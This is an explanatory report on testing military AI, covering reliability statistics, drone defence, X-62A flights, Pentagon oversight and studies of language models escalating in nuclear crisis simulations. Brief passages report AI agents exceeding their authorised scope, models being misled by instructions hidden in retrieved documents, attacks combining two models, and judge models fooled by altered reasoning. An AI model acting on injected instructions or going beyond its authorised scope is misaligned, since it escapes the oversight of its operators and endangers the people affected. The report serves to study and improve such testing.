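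An enemy can invalidate that estimate by creating smoke and decoys in every engagement. The failure rate for the whole battle could then be as high as 1 in 1,000, the upper limit for that condition, which is 10,000 times what the condition contributed to the estimate. Assessors can reasonably weight dust or rain by how often they occurred in past operations, because neither responds to the software. For anything the enemy controls, assessors should use the failure rate in the worst condition the enemy can create.

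In adversarial testing, a team searches for such conditions by trying decoys, camouflage and false signals until the software fails. This can quickly prove that a weakness exists, but 3,000 attempts without a failure do not show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because the team did not draw them at random from the attacks a future enemy will make. Littlewood and Strigini similarly considered stress testing more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability.

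### Copies that fail together

Adding a second program to check the first prevents fewer failures when some vehicles are hard for both to recognise. If two classifiers each miss 1 vehicle in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same vehicle only once in 10,000. But suppose that 2 per cent of vehicles stand under camouflage nets, and that each classifier misses half of those and no others. Each still misses 1 vehicle in 100 overall. Even if their errors under the nets are independent, both miss a quarter of the hidden vehicles, which is 1 in 200 of all vehicles. This combined failure rate is 50 times higher than the 1 in 10,000 calculated above.

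According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments found that using several separately written versions of a program improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, because showing that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing directly that the system almost never fails.

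Identical copies of an AI system can share a weakness and fail together. Suppose that each of 1,000 drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misidentifying a target on any given day. If their errors are independent, about one drone errs per day. If they share a weakness that appears only in an unusual light, none may err for 999 days, and all 1,000 may err on the next. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but commanders need to prepare for the second quite differently. Testers would also learn almost nothing about that weakness by flying all 1,000 drones on a single day, because they would be testing in only one day's light.

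### How strict the threshold should be

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that armed forces hold AI to weaker thresholds than other safety-critical systems must meet. The institute considers many evaluations of AI models too narrow to support claims about safety-critical use. It also says that company secrecy and military classification together prevent outsiders from checking the thresholds, and that people justify risky systems by citing abilities they may gain later.

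Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that military systems often had lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. They explained that protection from the enemy depends largely on advanced technology, while protection from a system's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs. A pilot might reasonably accept less reliable software if it also makes the aircraft harder to shoot down. This reasoning does not extend to civilians near a target, who bear the risk of a fault but get none of the protection.

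Defenders of military AI can reply that it should be compared with human performance. Littlewood and Strigini themselves point out that human surgeons make many errors, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients. Requiring a failure rate of one in a billion from such a robot would leave patients with the more dangerous alternative. Similarly, a moderately dependable AI could make fewer errors than tired soldiers identifying vehicles at night.

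The reply is sound in principle, but the comparison requires more tests. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars with a death rate 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate the difference, 40 times the distance in their simplest test. The calculation uses 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

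Their formula requires far fewer trials when errors are common. If soldiers misidentify 5 per cent of vehicles and software 4 per cent, about 2,500 trials would be enough to detect the difference. If the error rates were 1 in 1,000 and 0.8 in 1,000, it would take about 124,000. Both figures assume that testers know the human error rate exactly. American officials count road deaths every year, and the rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Hardly any army has comparable figures for mistaken attacks.

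Khlaaf's concern about who chooses the threshold also applies to the human baseline. A developer who compares software with exhausted soldiers working without sensors sets a low standard. A fair comparison would use well-equipped soldiers under the conditions of the task. It would show which option is safer, though not whether either is safe enough.

### Which tasks produce enough trials

Trials are easy to run when the cases already exist, a failure hurts nobody, and someone can quickly determine the right answer. A depot that handles 10,000 parts a day meets all three conditions. Its staff could check 3,000 sorted parts within days, and the depot would handle about 3 million parts in a year.

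In image triage, if an analyst needs two minutes to label an image, 3,000 images take 100 hours. Three million would take 100,000 hours, more than 50 years of work for one person. Testers can therefore support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for one region and season, but rarely 1 in a million.

Infrequently used software can be an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. A program with ten inputs per second would need 1.14 million years of testing, while one with a single input per day would need 1.3 years. A program that calculates a convoy's daily fuel needs might qualify, since a second program can check its arithmetic. But Butler and Finelli caution that judging each answer often takes longer than producing it.

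| Task | Source of trials | Claim that trials could support |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting spare parts | Daily work, checked by staff | 1 in 1,000 within days, perhaps one in a million within years |
| Image triage | Archived images with confirmed labels | 1 in 1,000 for a stated region and season |
| Missile interception | Many simulations, few live firings | A low rate in simulation, but only about 1 in 10 from 30 live firings without a failure |
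| Terminal guidance | Simulations and test ranges | A useful rate against known vehicles and decoys, not against new ones |
| Nominating people as targets | Past cases with disputed or unknown answers | None that is reliable |
| Advice on nuclear release | A handful of past crises | None |

For missile interception, engineers can use the live firings to check the simulation rather than relying on them as the only tests. Relying on simulation is easier to defend for predicting a missile's path than for telling a missile from an airliner.

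Software that nominates people as targets is hard to test because the correct answer may stay unknown. Salako and Muhammad describe a milder version of this problem in driverless cars. If a safety monitor brakes and there is no crash, nobody has observed whether the car would have crashed otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct the event in a simulation. After an army kills a man because software identified him as a courier, it may never learn whether he was one. Thousands of such strikes would add uses of the software without adding reliable trials.

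AI advice for a nuclear crisis is hard to test because there may be no known right answer to score it against, and there have been too few real crises to use as test cases. A computer can generate 3,000 crises overnight, but programmers or another model determine how the leaders in them behave. Those trials would put an upper bound only on how often the advice fails against simulated leaders, and there are not enough real crises to check how closely those leaders resemble real ones.

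## How trials establish an operating envelope

Even 3 million successful trials support a safety claim only for conditions like those in the trials. Testers therefore start by declaring the operating envelope, then choose trials that cover it. Richard and colleagues use the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of test and evaluation as a way to understand systems, improve them, and assure that they are safe and fit for purpose. Improvement can conflict with assurance, because a developer improves a system by changing it after every failure, and assuring it requires leaving it alone long enough to measure it.

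### Declaring the envelope and choosing scenarios

Suppose an air base wants an automatic gun that detects small drones and shoots them down. Its envelope might cover drones of up to 25 kilograms flying below 300 metres, in winds of up to 15 metres per second, with no friendly helicopter within 2 kilometres. An instrument or a duty officer can check each limit. "Normal conditions" would be useless as an envelope, because two officers could disagree about whether a foggy morning is normal. Testers would check the edge of the envelope, as British projects must, by flying drones at 290 and 310 metres and confirming that the gun does not fire above the limit.

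Trials cannot cover every combination of conditions. Five conditions (drone type, weather, light, air traffic and jamming) with four settings each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 scenarios includes every pair of settings, such as fog with heavy traffic. But it includes only a quarter of the combinations of any three conditions, so it could easily miss a fault that appears only when fog, dusk and heavy traffic occur together. Such designs work when most failures involve only a few factors. Richard and colleagues caution that nobody has validated this assumption for agentic systems.

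Testers can simulate all 1,024 combinations many times and pick the ones with the worst results for live trials. They should then compare the live results with the simulated ones. If the radar loses a drone at 1,500 metres in simulation but at 900 metres in a live trial, they have to correct the simulation before relying on it.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that Pentagon test policy require this kind of repeated testing with digital twins, which are simulations that engineers keep updated to match a real system. It also recommended involving testers in planning each purchase and getting continuing advice from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

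### From simulator to aircraft

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. AI agents flew it in 2022 and 2023 under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. The agents trained in simulation first, and safety pilots aboard could take over. DARPA reported in 2024 that the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in less than a year.

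The team widened the limits in steps. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to offensive ones, and in 2023 they flew simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from a collision. A safety pilot could hardly notice an error, decide and act in that time, so the flights also needed rules that kept the aircraft off a collision course. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

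Twenty-one flights without a serious failure are weak evidence of reliability. The calculation behind the 3/n bound puts the failure rate below about 13 per cent per flight, and only if the software stayed the same. The flights are better evidence about the method, and suggest that a team can change flight-critical software quickly without losing an aircraft, as long as a pilot is aboard and the limits widen gradually.

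Much remained untested. The combat was simulated, so the agents released no weapons. A friendly pilot flew the other aircraft, and the agents faced no sensor jamming or decoys. They also did not have to find their opponent. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes earlier AI testing as relying on simulated target data.

Later flights filled some of these gaps. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes a flight at more than 550 miles per hour in which an AI-controlled F-16 carrying Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, pursued a crewed jet. In April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. If no attempt failed and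 each was independent, the failure rate is below about 11 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the intercepts within a flight were so similar that each flight counts as one trial, that limit rises to about 31 per cent.

In the same month, the team tested safety rules that keep the aircraft within limits its users set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Such rules are a form of runtime assurance and could eventually do part of the safety pilot's job.

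The work has also moved to ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying an F-16 converted under a programme called VENOM. *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* (Taylor, 2026) reports that a pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control, and that the conversion leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged. Keeping that software unchanged makes it easier to argue that what engineers know about the F-16 still applies. But the X-62A results don't automatically carry over to new agents or to the multi-aircraft flights DARPA plans next.

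### Attacking, fielding and monitoring the system

After trials against a friendly opponent, a separate team should attack the system. At the air base, the team might build a drone that looks like a bird on radar. Attackers can also exploit software that reads text. A language model receives documents and commands in the same form, so it may follow an instruction that an enemy has hidden in a retrieved document. Checking the document's format would not reveal the hidden instruction.

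The team should attack the whole system as well as its parts. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which an attacker obtained harmful output less than 3 per cent of the time from either of two models alone, but 43 per cent of the time by combining them. The experiment shows why testing models separately is not enough, although it did not involve military software. The tests also need containment. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their own evaluations of cyber capabilities.

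The base can then field its system in stages. The system might first run in shadow mode, making decisions that nobody acts on while the guards work as before. Next it could alert the guards, then aim the gun but fire only if a person approves, and finally fire by itself in one sector. The base should decide before each stage which results would justify the next, because after months of effort almost any result can look good enough.

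Monitoring continues the trial after the system enters service. Suppose the system misidentifies 1 per cent of objects at first, and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. An alarm that uses the previous week as its baseline and sounds when the rate rises by half a percentage point will stay silent, although the error rate reaches 4 per cent after 30 weeks. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using a fixed baseline alongside any baseline that updates itself.

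After a system changes, testers have to decide which evidence still holds. New software for recognising drones invalidates the recognition tests, but not the tests of a mechanical stop that the software cannot affect. According to MeriTalk, Pentagon rules in effect since 8 September 2026 require developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The rules also require developers to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test software. These records make it much easier to trace which tests a change affects.

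### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

This sequence assumes that soldiers use the same system that testers measured. To find out how well that assumption holds for agentic systems, Richard and colleagues examined 26 public documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They extracted 240 testing practices from the documents and identified eight assumptions behind them, which fall into four clusters. They concluded that agents weaken all eight.

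| Cluster | What established tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | It combines tools into plans that nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources as it works |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and platforms stay the same | It can gain tools or subagents after certification |
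| Stability | Repeated trials come from one stable process | Small early differences change every later step |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while the software version does not |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Parts that work alone also work together | One agent's free text becomes another agent's input |
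| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | It acts faster, and its behaviour is harder to predict |

In one of their examples, an agent proposes two reassignments of army units. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The second removes the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who puts both in the class "unit reassignment" may sample only the harmless one.

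In another example, an agent maintains a picture of nearby ships from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with what the sensors observed, and the relieving officer cannot tell them apart. The software version has not changed since the test, so nothing prompts anyone to test again.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim that an agentic system behaves acceptably. They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods mature:

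- **Specifiability:** people trust the agent only for a bounded mission; testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when its final answer looks acceptable; and software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect.
- **Stability:** testers can tell a real change in behaviour from noise; they can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified; and an authorised correction reaches every affected part of the system in time.
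- **Composability:** testers measure the assembled system again instead of relying on tests of its parts; they can observe the messages between agents; they can trace a failure to its origin and see how errors spread; and they can detect capabilities or goals that appear only in the assembly.

A bounded mission envelope limits an agent's role as well as the places and weather in which it can operate. For example, an agent might propose supply routes for one division, using specified maps and fuel records, with no access to operations plans. Testers can then sample cases within these limits instead of trying to list everything the agent might do. The idea comes partly from driverless cars, and Richard and colleagues note that it transfers imperfectly. Engineers can list road types and speeds, but an enemy tries to create conditions that the envelope doesn't cover.

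To judge a plan and not just its result, testers need a record of every step. Another language model can assess these records, but such judges are easy to mislead. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false positives by up to 90 per cent. They consider language-model judges better suited to exploration than to certification.

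To measure run-to-run variation, testers give an agent the same task many times with the same software, tools and starting memory. Variation grows with task length. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of choosing correctly at each step has an 82 per cent chance of completing 20 steps without an error, if the errors are independent. In practice, errors are often not independent, because one mistake changes the agent's next input.

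Without this measurement, nobody can tell whether an agent has changed. Suppose a planning agent respects a fuel limit in 94 of 100 runs before deployment and in 88 of 100 a month later. If the agent had not changed, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 14 per cent of the time. With 1,000 runs each and the same percentages, it would very rarely occur by chance. In research, too, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs, according to a 2026 paper that Richard and colleagues cite.

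Richard and colleagues propose that evidence should also expire when specified conditions are met, instead of on a fixed date, with a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. For the planning agent, approval might lapse when someone connects a new database or when the agent's results leave the measured range. Testers could check the range by giving the same tasks to the current agent and a frozen copy of the certified version, then comparing their answers. A fixed date would still be a sensible backstop, since monitoring can miss a change.

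The study mostly proposes methods rather than testing them. It uses descriptions of agents and tests to infer how agents weaken the assumptions, without running trials to measure the effect. Many of the methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. Classified programmes may already do better than the public documents suggest.

The ten claims also omit supervisability, because it requires research on human operators. The study leaves the fielding authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it does not specify how large a change in behaviour should trigger new tests or withdrawal. For now, the eight assumptions are therefore more useful as a list of questions for a test plan than the ten claims are as a standard.

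### What rigorous testing of Agent Network would require

The US Department of War promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it announced Agent Network, its system of agents that offer commanders options. If the agents choose which sources to consult, a test that gives them a fixed folder of reports will not reproduce their work. If they remember earlier shifts, a test result from June may no longer apply in September. Guidance from the Pentagon's digital and AI office (2024), which Richard and colleagues cite, notes that an assembled system can behave in ways that testers cannot trace to any one component.

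A testable claim would be much narrower than the announcement. It might cover only agents that plan ammunition resupply in one theatre, use 12 named databases and cannot issue orders. It could state that fewer than 1 in 100 of the plans they propose break a stated limit on fuel or road capacity. Three hundred independent scenarios without a failure would support that claim, provided that the scenarios represent the theatre and the agents have not changed since the trial.

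No comparable trials exist for options about whom to attack, because the right answer often stays unknown. The department could truthfully report that it had rigorously tested the network for resupply while commanders used the same network for targeting. Outsiders would need to know which tasks the tests cover to judge the department's promise.

### When delay is also a risk

Slow testing can also lead to deaths. On 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed a memorandum to speed up approval of counter-drone systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials must treat delays as operational risks. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

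Suppose four hostile drones reach a base each month and a new system would stop half of them. A six-month delay would let through 12 drones that the system would have stopped. Suppose also that the system wrongly fires at 1 in 1,000 civilian aircraft that pass within range. At a busy base with 500 such aircraft a month, it would be expected to fire at three of them in six months. At a remote base with five a month, the expected number is 0.03. With the same test results, there is a strong case for using the system now at the remote base but not at the busy one.

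The memo also requires officials to share test results. According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department's announcement as reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, a military service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, which saves time without losing evidence. ExecutiveGov also describes a looser rule that requires officials to use existing test results to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. Bases that face the same drones can have very different air traffic, so a second base can reuse the measured detection rate but has to count its own aircraft.

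Some of the memo's procedures push officials towards approval. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, and requesters must notify Hegseth's office if they get no answer within 30 days. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a version dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections it describes concern which lawyers handle the reviews, not how the systems are tested. The department maintains that the memo does not permit compromises to the safety of the public or department personnel. Officials could check this claim more easily if they recorded the risk of each approval as carefully as the risk of each refusal.

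The memo also tells officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Such an approval is a safe experiment only if people can correct failures before they do serious harm and someone collects and evaluates the results. A sensor that only alerts guards can meet both conditions. If it identifies 50 objects a day for 60 days and the guards check each one with a camera, the base will have checked 3,000 identifications. If all are correct and independent, the base can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

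But those 60 days may include too few hostile drones to show how often the sensor misses them. The base can fly its own drones past the sensor to test it. Three hundred flights without a miss would put the miss rate below 1 in 100 for those types of drone. The approval should also list the failures that would suspend it, and should end on day 60 unless someone has evaluated the results. Otherwise officials could keep renewing it without learning anything.

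Trying out an automatic gun beside a busy runway is unsafe because its first error could kill everyone aboard an airliner. The commander could approve the sensor and keep the gun locked, or allow automatic fire only while the airfield is closed. With conditional approvals like these, the commander doesn't have to judge the whole system as either ready or not.

### The Pentagon's independent testing office

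Faster approval makes independent checks of the evidence more important, but the Pentagon has reduced its capacity for them. Each US military service runs its own tests, while the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation sets policy for them and oversees major programmes (NavyCRF, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*). In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. In the memo, he projected savings of 300 million dollars a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the cuts were partly a response to the office's plans to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile defence system.

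GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects, and Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports the figures. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing, merged or ended. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. The office's staff fear that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

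The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and the one for networked systems, space and missile defence. It created new units for cyber and space, but staff reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which they need to judge whether a system has faced realistic jamming. GAO (2026) adds that the end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, although it did not identify a case of this.

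In November 2025, Hegseth defended the wider reform of weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That trade can make sense for a system that soldiers can test cheaply and switch off. But an undiscovered fault in a weapon becomes an operational risk once the weapon is in use, and with fewer independent evaluators the department is less likely to find the fault before then.

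The public can now see less of the evidence too. In August 2026 two members of Congress protested that the office had removed its reports from public view, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Readers now need a Defense Department access card, even for reports that had been public for years. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the documents. That danger is plausible for detailed test data, but it is a weaker reason to withhold every annual summary. If the office evaluates Agent Network under the same policy, the public will not be able to read the findings.

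## Experiments on language models in crises and on the people who supervise AI

Researchers can't score advice about a nuclear crisis against right answers, so they give language models invented crises and record what the models recommend. Other researchers test whether people notice when a machine's advice is wrong. A claim that decision support is safe usually needs both kinds of evidence, because it depends on a person reviewing the advice.

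### The first simulations

Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran wargames in which language models acted for invented nations. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Jensen and colleagues write only that the models' responses can be more aggressive. The comparison with people makes the 2024 study especially useful, because a high rate of escalation is hard to interpret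 without knowing how often people escalate in the same exercise.

### A nuclear crisis played by models

Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns across seven scenarios.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being accidentally escalated by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

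In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, escalation reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2.

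GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called the model restrained. Payne therefore recommends varying the time limit in safety tests. He also cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario.

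The 95 per cent figure represents 20 of 21 games. If the games were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 76 per cent to almost 100, and it would apply only to these models under these rules. Counting by game also produces a high figure because an average game contained about 31 decisions. Even a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to nuclear use in 47 per cent of games.

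### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, published a much larger test in August 2026. The models answered single questions and had no opponent, so the test does not replicate Payne's study. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by inserting different countries and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which produced 380,560 answers.

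In the escalation scenarios, a model recommended one of five courses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

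The researchers measured inconsistency in several ways. The simplest is the share of prompts for which all five answers match. They also counted the prompts for which a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A third measure, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

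The agreement score equals 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. For escalation, the difference between no escalation and a nuclear threat counts as a larger disagreement than the difference between a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

| Model | All five answers match | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72 per cent | 13 per cent | 0.78 |
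| ERNIE 4.5 | 49 per cent | 17 per cent | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 per cent | 17 per cent | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 per cent | 21 per cent | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 | 37 per cent | 27 per cent | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.62 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31 per cent | 34 per cent | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 per cent | 42 per cent | 0.46 |

Across all models, the five answers matched for 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. If every prompt were equally uncertain, a model would give its usual answer about 84 per cent of the time, and at least four answers would match for roughly 83 per cent of prompts. The actual share is 67 per cent, so consistency varies between prompts, from nearly fixed answers to something closer to an even split. A staff that knew which questions produced unstable answers could avoid using the software for them.

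Inconsistent answers limit a model's technical predictability, because an officer who asks once sees only one of the answers the model might have given. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs of one scenario, a tester has an 80 per cent chance of missing that recommendation with one run and a 33 per cent chance with five. The tester needs 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

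But a model that answers consistently may still be dangerous. Gemini was the most stable model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. By contrast, Jensen and colleagues found that 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts that also produced non-nuclear ones, which means that much of its apparent aggression was instability.

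The measurements depend partly on the settings. The team used a temperature of 1, which leaves considerable randomness in the choice of words, and shuffled the options before each run. The order of the options mattered little in the escalation scenarios, where models chose each of the five positions between 17 and 23 per cent of the time. In the arms control scenarios, which had two options, Llama chose the second one in 65 per cent of its answers. A lower temperature would probably make repeated answers more alike, but a change in wording could still change the advice.

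### Prompts, games and human players

Critics can object that such results reflect the prompt more than the model, and the difference in GPT-5.2's behaviour between the two recent studies supports this objection. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to single questions in the other study.

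Jensen and colleagues measured the effect of wording directly by adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM. They found no significant change for the other five models. The country the model advised had a larger effect. Averaged over all models, 31 per cent of recommendations were nuclear when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States.

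Some of this sensitivity may be justified, because a threat to a state's survival is a reason to consider stronger measures, and nuclear doctrines differ. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues examined closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The objection therefore weakens claims about a model's general character, but the model is no safer to consult, since an officer's choice of words will also affect its advice. The objection also doesn't explain why results differed between repeated runs with the same wording.

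The list of options can also distort results. When the team added "None of the above" as an option in a sample of 64 escalation answers, models chose it 12 times. In arms control they chose it 14 times out of 24, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. A model that has to choose between cooperating and refusing may look more hostile than it would in a free conversation.

Another objection is that the models were playing a game. Under Payne's rules, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but deaths did not count towards victory. A model that never conceded may therefore have understood the scoring correctly. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

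Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same game and each kept its style whichever country it played. This is good evidence that the historical setting did not dictate every move, but it doesn't show that the overall level of escalation would stay as high if the rules rewarded peace. Running the same scenarios with a scoring rule that makes both sides lose heavily after any nuclear use could test this.

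People also escalate in wargames, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play their scenarios. Payne contrasts the models with real leaders, none of whom has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but real leaders face real destruction, unlike players in an exercise. He acknowledges that the historical record may overstate human restraint because it contains only crises that ended without nuclear use.

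A fairer comparison would have groups of officers play the same game under the same rules. If the officers used tactical nuclear weapons in 19 of 20 games, the rules would explain most of Payne's result, whereas 2 of 20 would make the models the more likely explanation. Until someone runs that comparison, his figure is a warning about these models, but it cannot show that they are more dangerous than the people they would advise.

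### What simulations can show about advice to commanders

Simulations are most useful for disproving claims. If a developer says that an assistant never recommends a nuclear threat in a dispute over fishing rights, one such recommendation in a simulation disproves this.

Simulations cannot show how often a language model would fail in a real crisis. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few models of military operations, apart from those based on physics, have been adequately validated. Repeated runs can show how often a language model recommends a blockade, but not how the other government would respond to one.

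A headquarters could still learn a lot about a language model before using it for planning. Testers would run each scenario many times, giving the model the same instructions, documents and tools it will have when officers use it. They would vary details that should not affect the advice, such as the order of the options, and treat any change in the recommendation as a fault. For details that might legitimately affect the advice, such as a deadline, specialists would write down beforehand which changes they consider justified.

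Such a test could justify narrow uses. An assistant that lists the same supply constraints in every run, whatever the deadline, might be useful for checking plans. If the same assistant recommends a nuclear threat in one run and negotiations in the next, staff should not ask it to rank responses to a crisis. Showing the commander all its answers would reveal the inconsistency but not which answer is best.

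### Experiments on automation bias

Most proposals for military AI rely on a person to reject bad output. Supervisors of agentic systems also have to watch what the software does, because developers reported in 2026 that advanced agents did not always stay within their authorised scope. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such cases that July.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to advice. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as wing shape. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether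 its recommendation was correct.

People with a moderate background in AI relied on the AI most. Their estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. People were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds.

Switching to the AI's answer can be the right choice, because the advice may be correct and the person's first answer wrong. The task was also hard for the participants, who got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing between two answers would give 50. A person who is nearly guessing can reasonably accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about how often trained staff would miss its errors.

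Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of switching to wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for the other participants.

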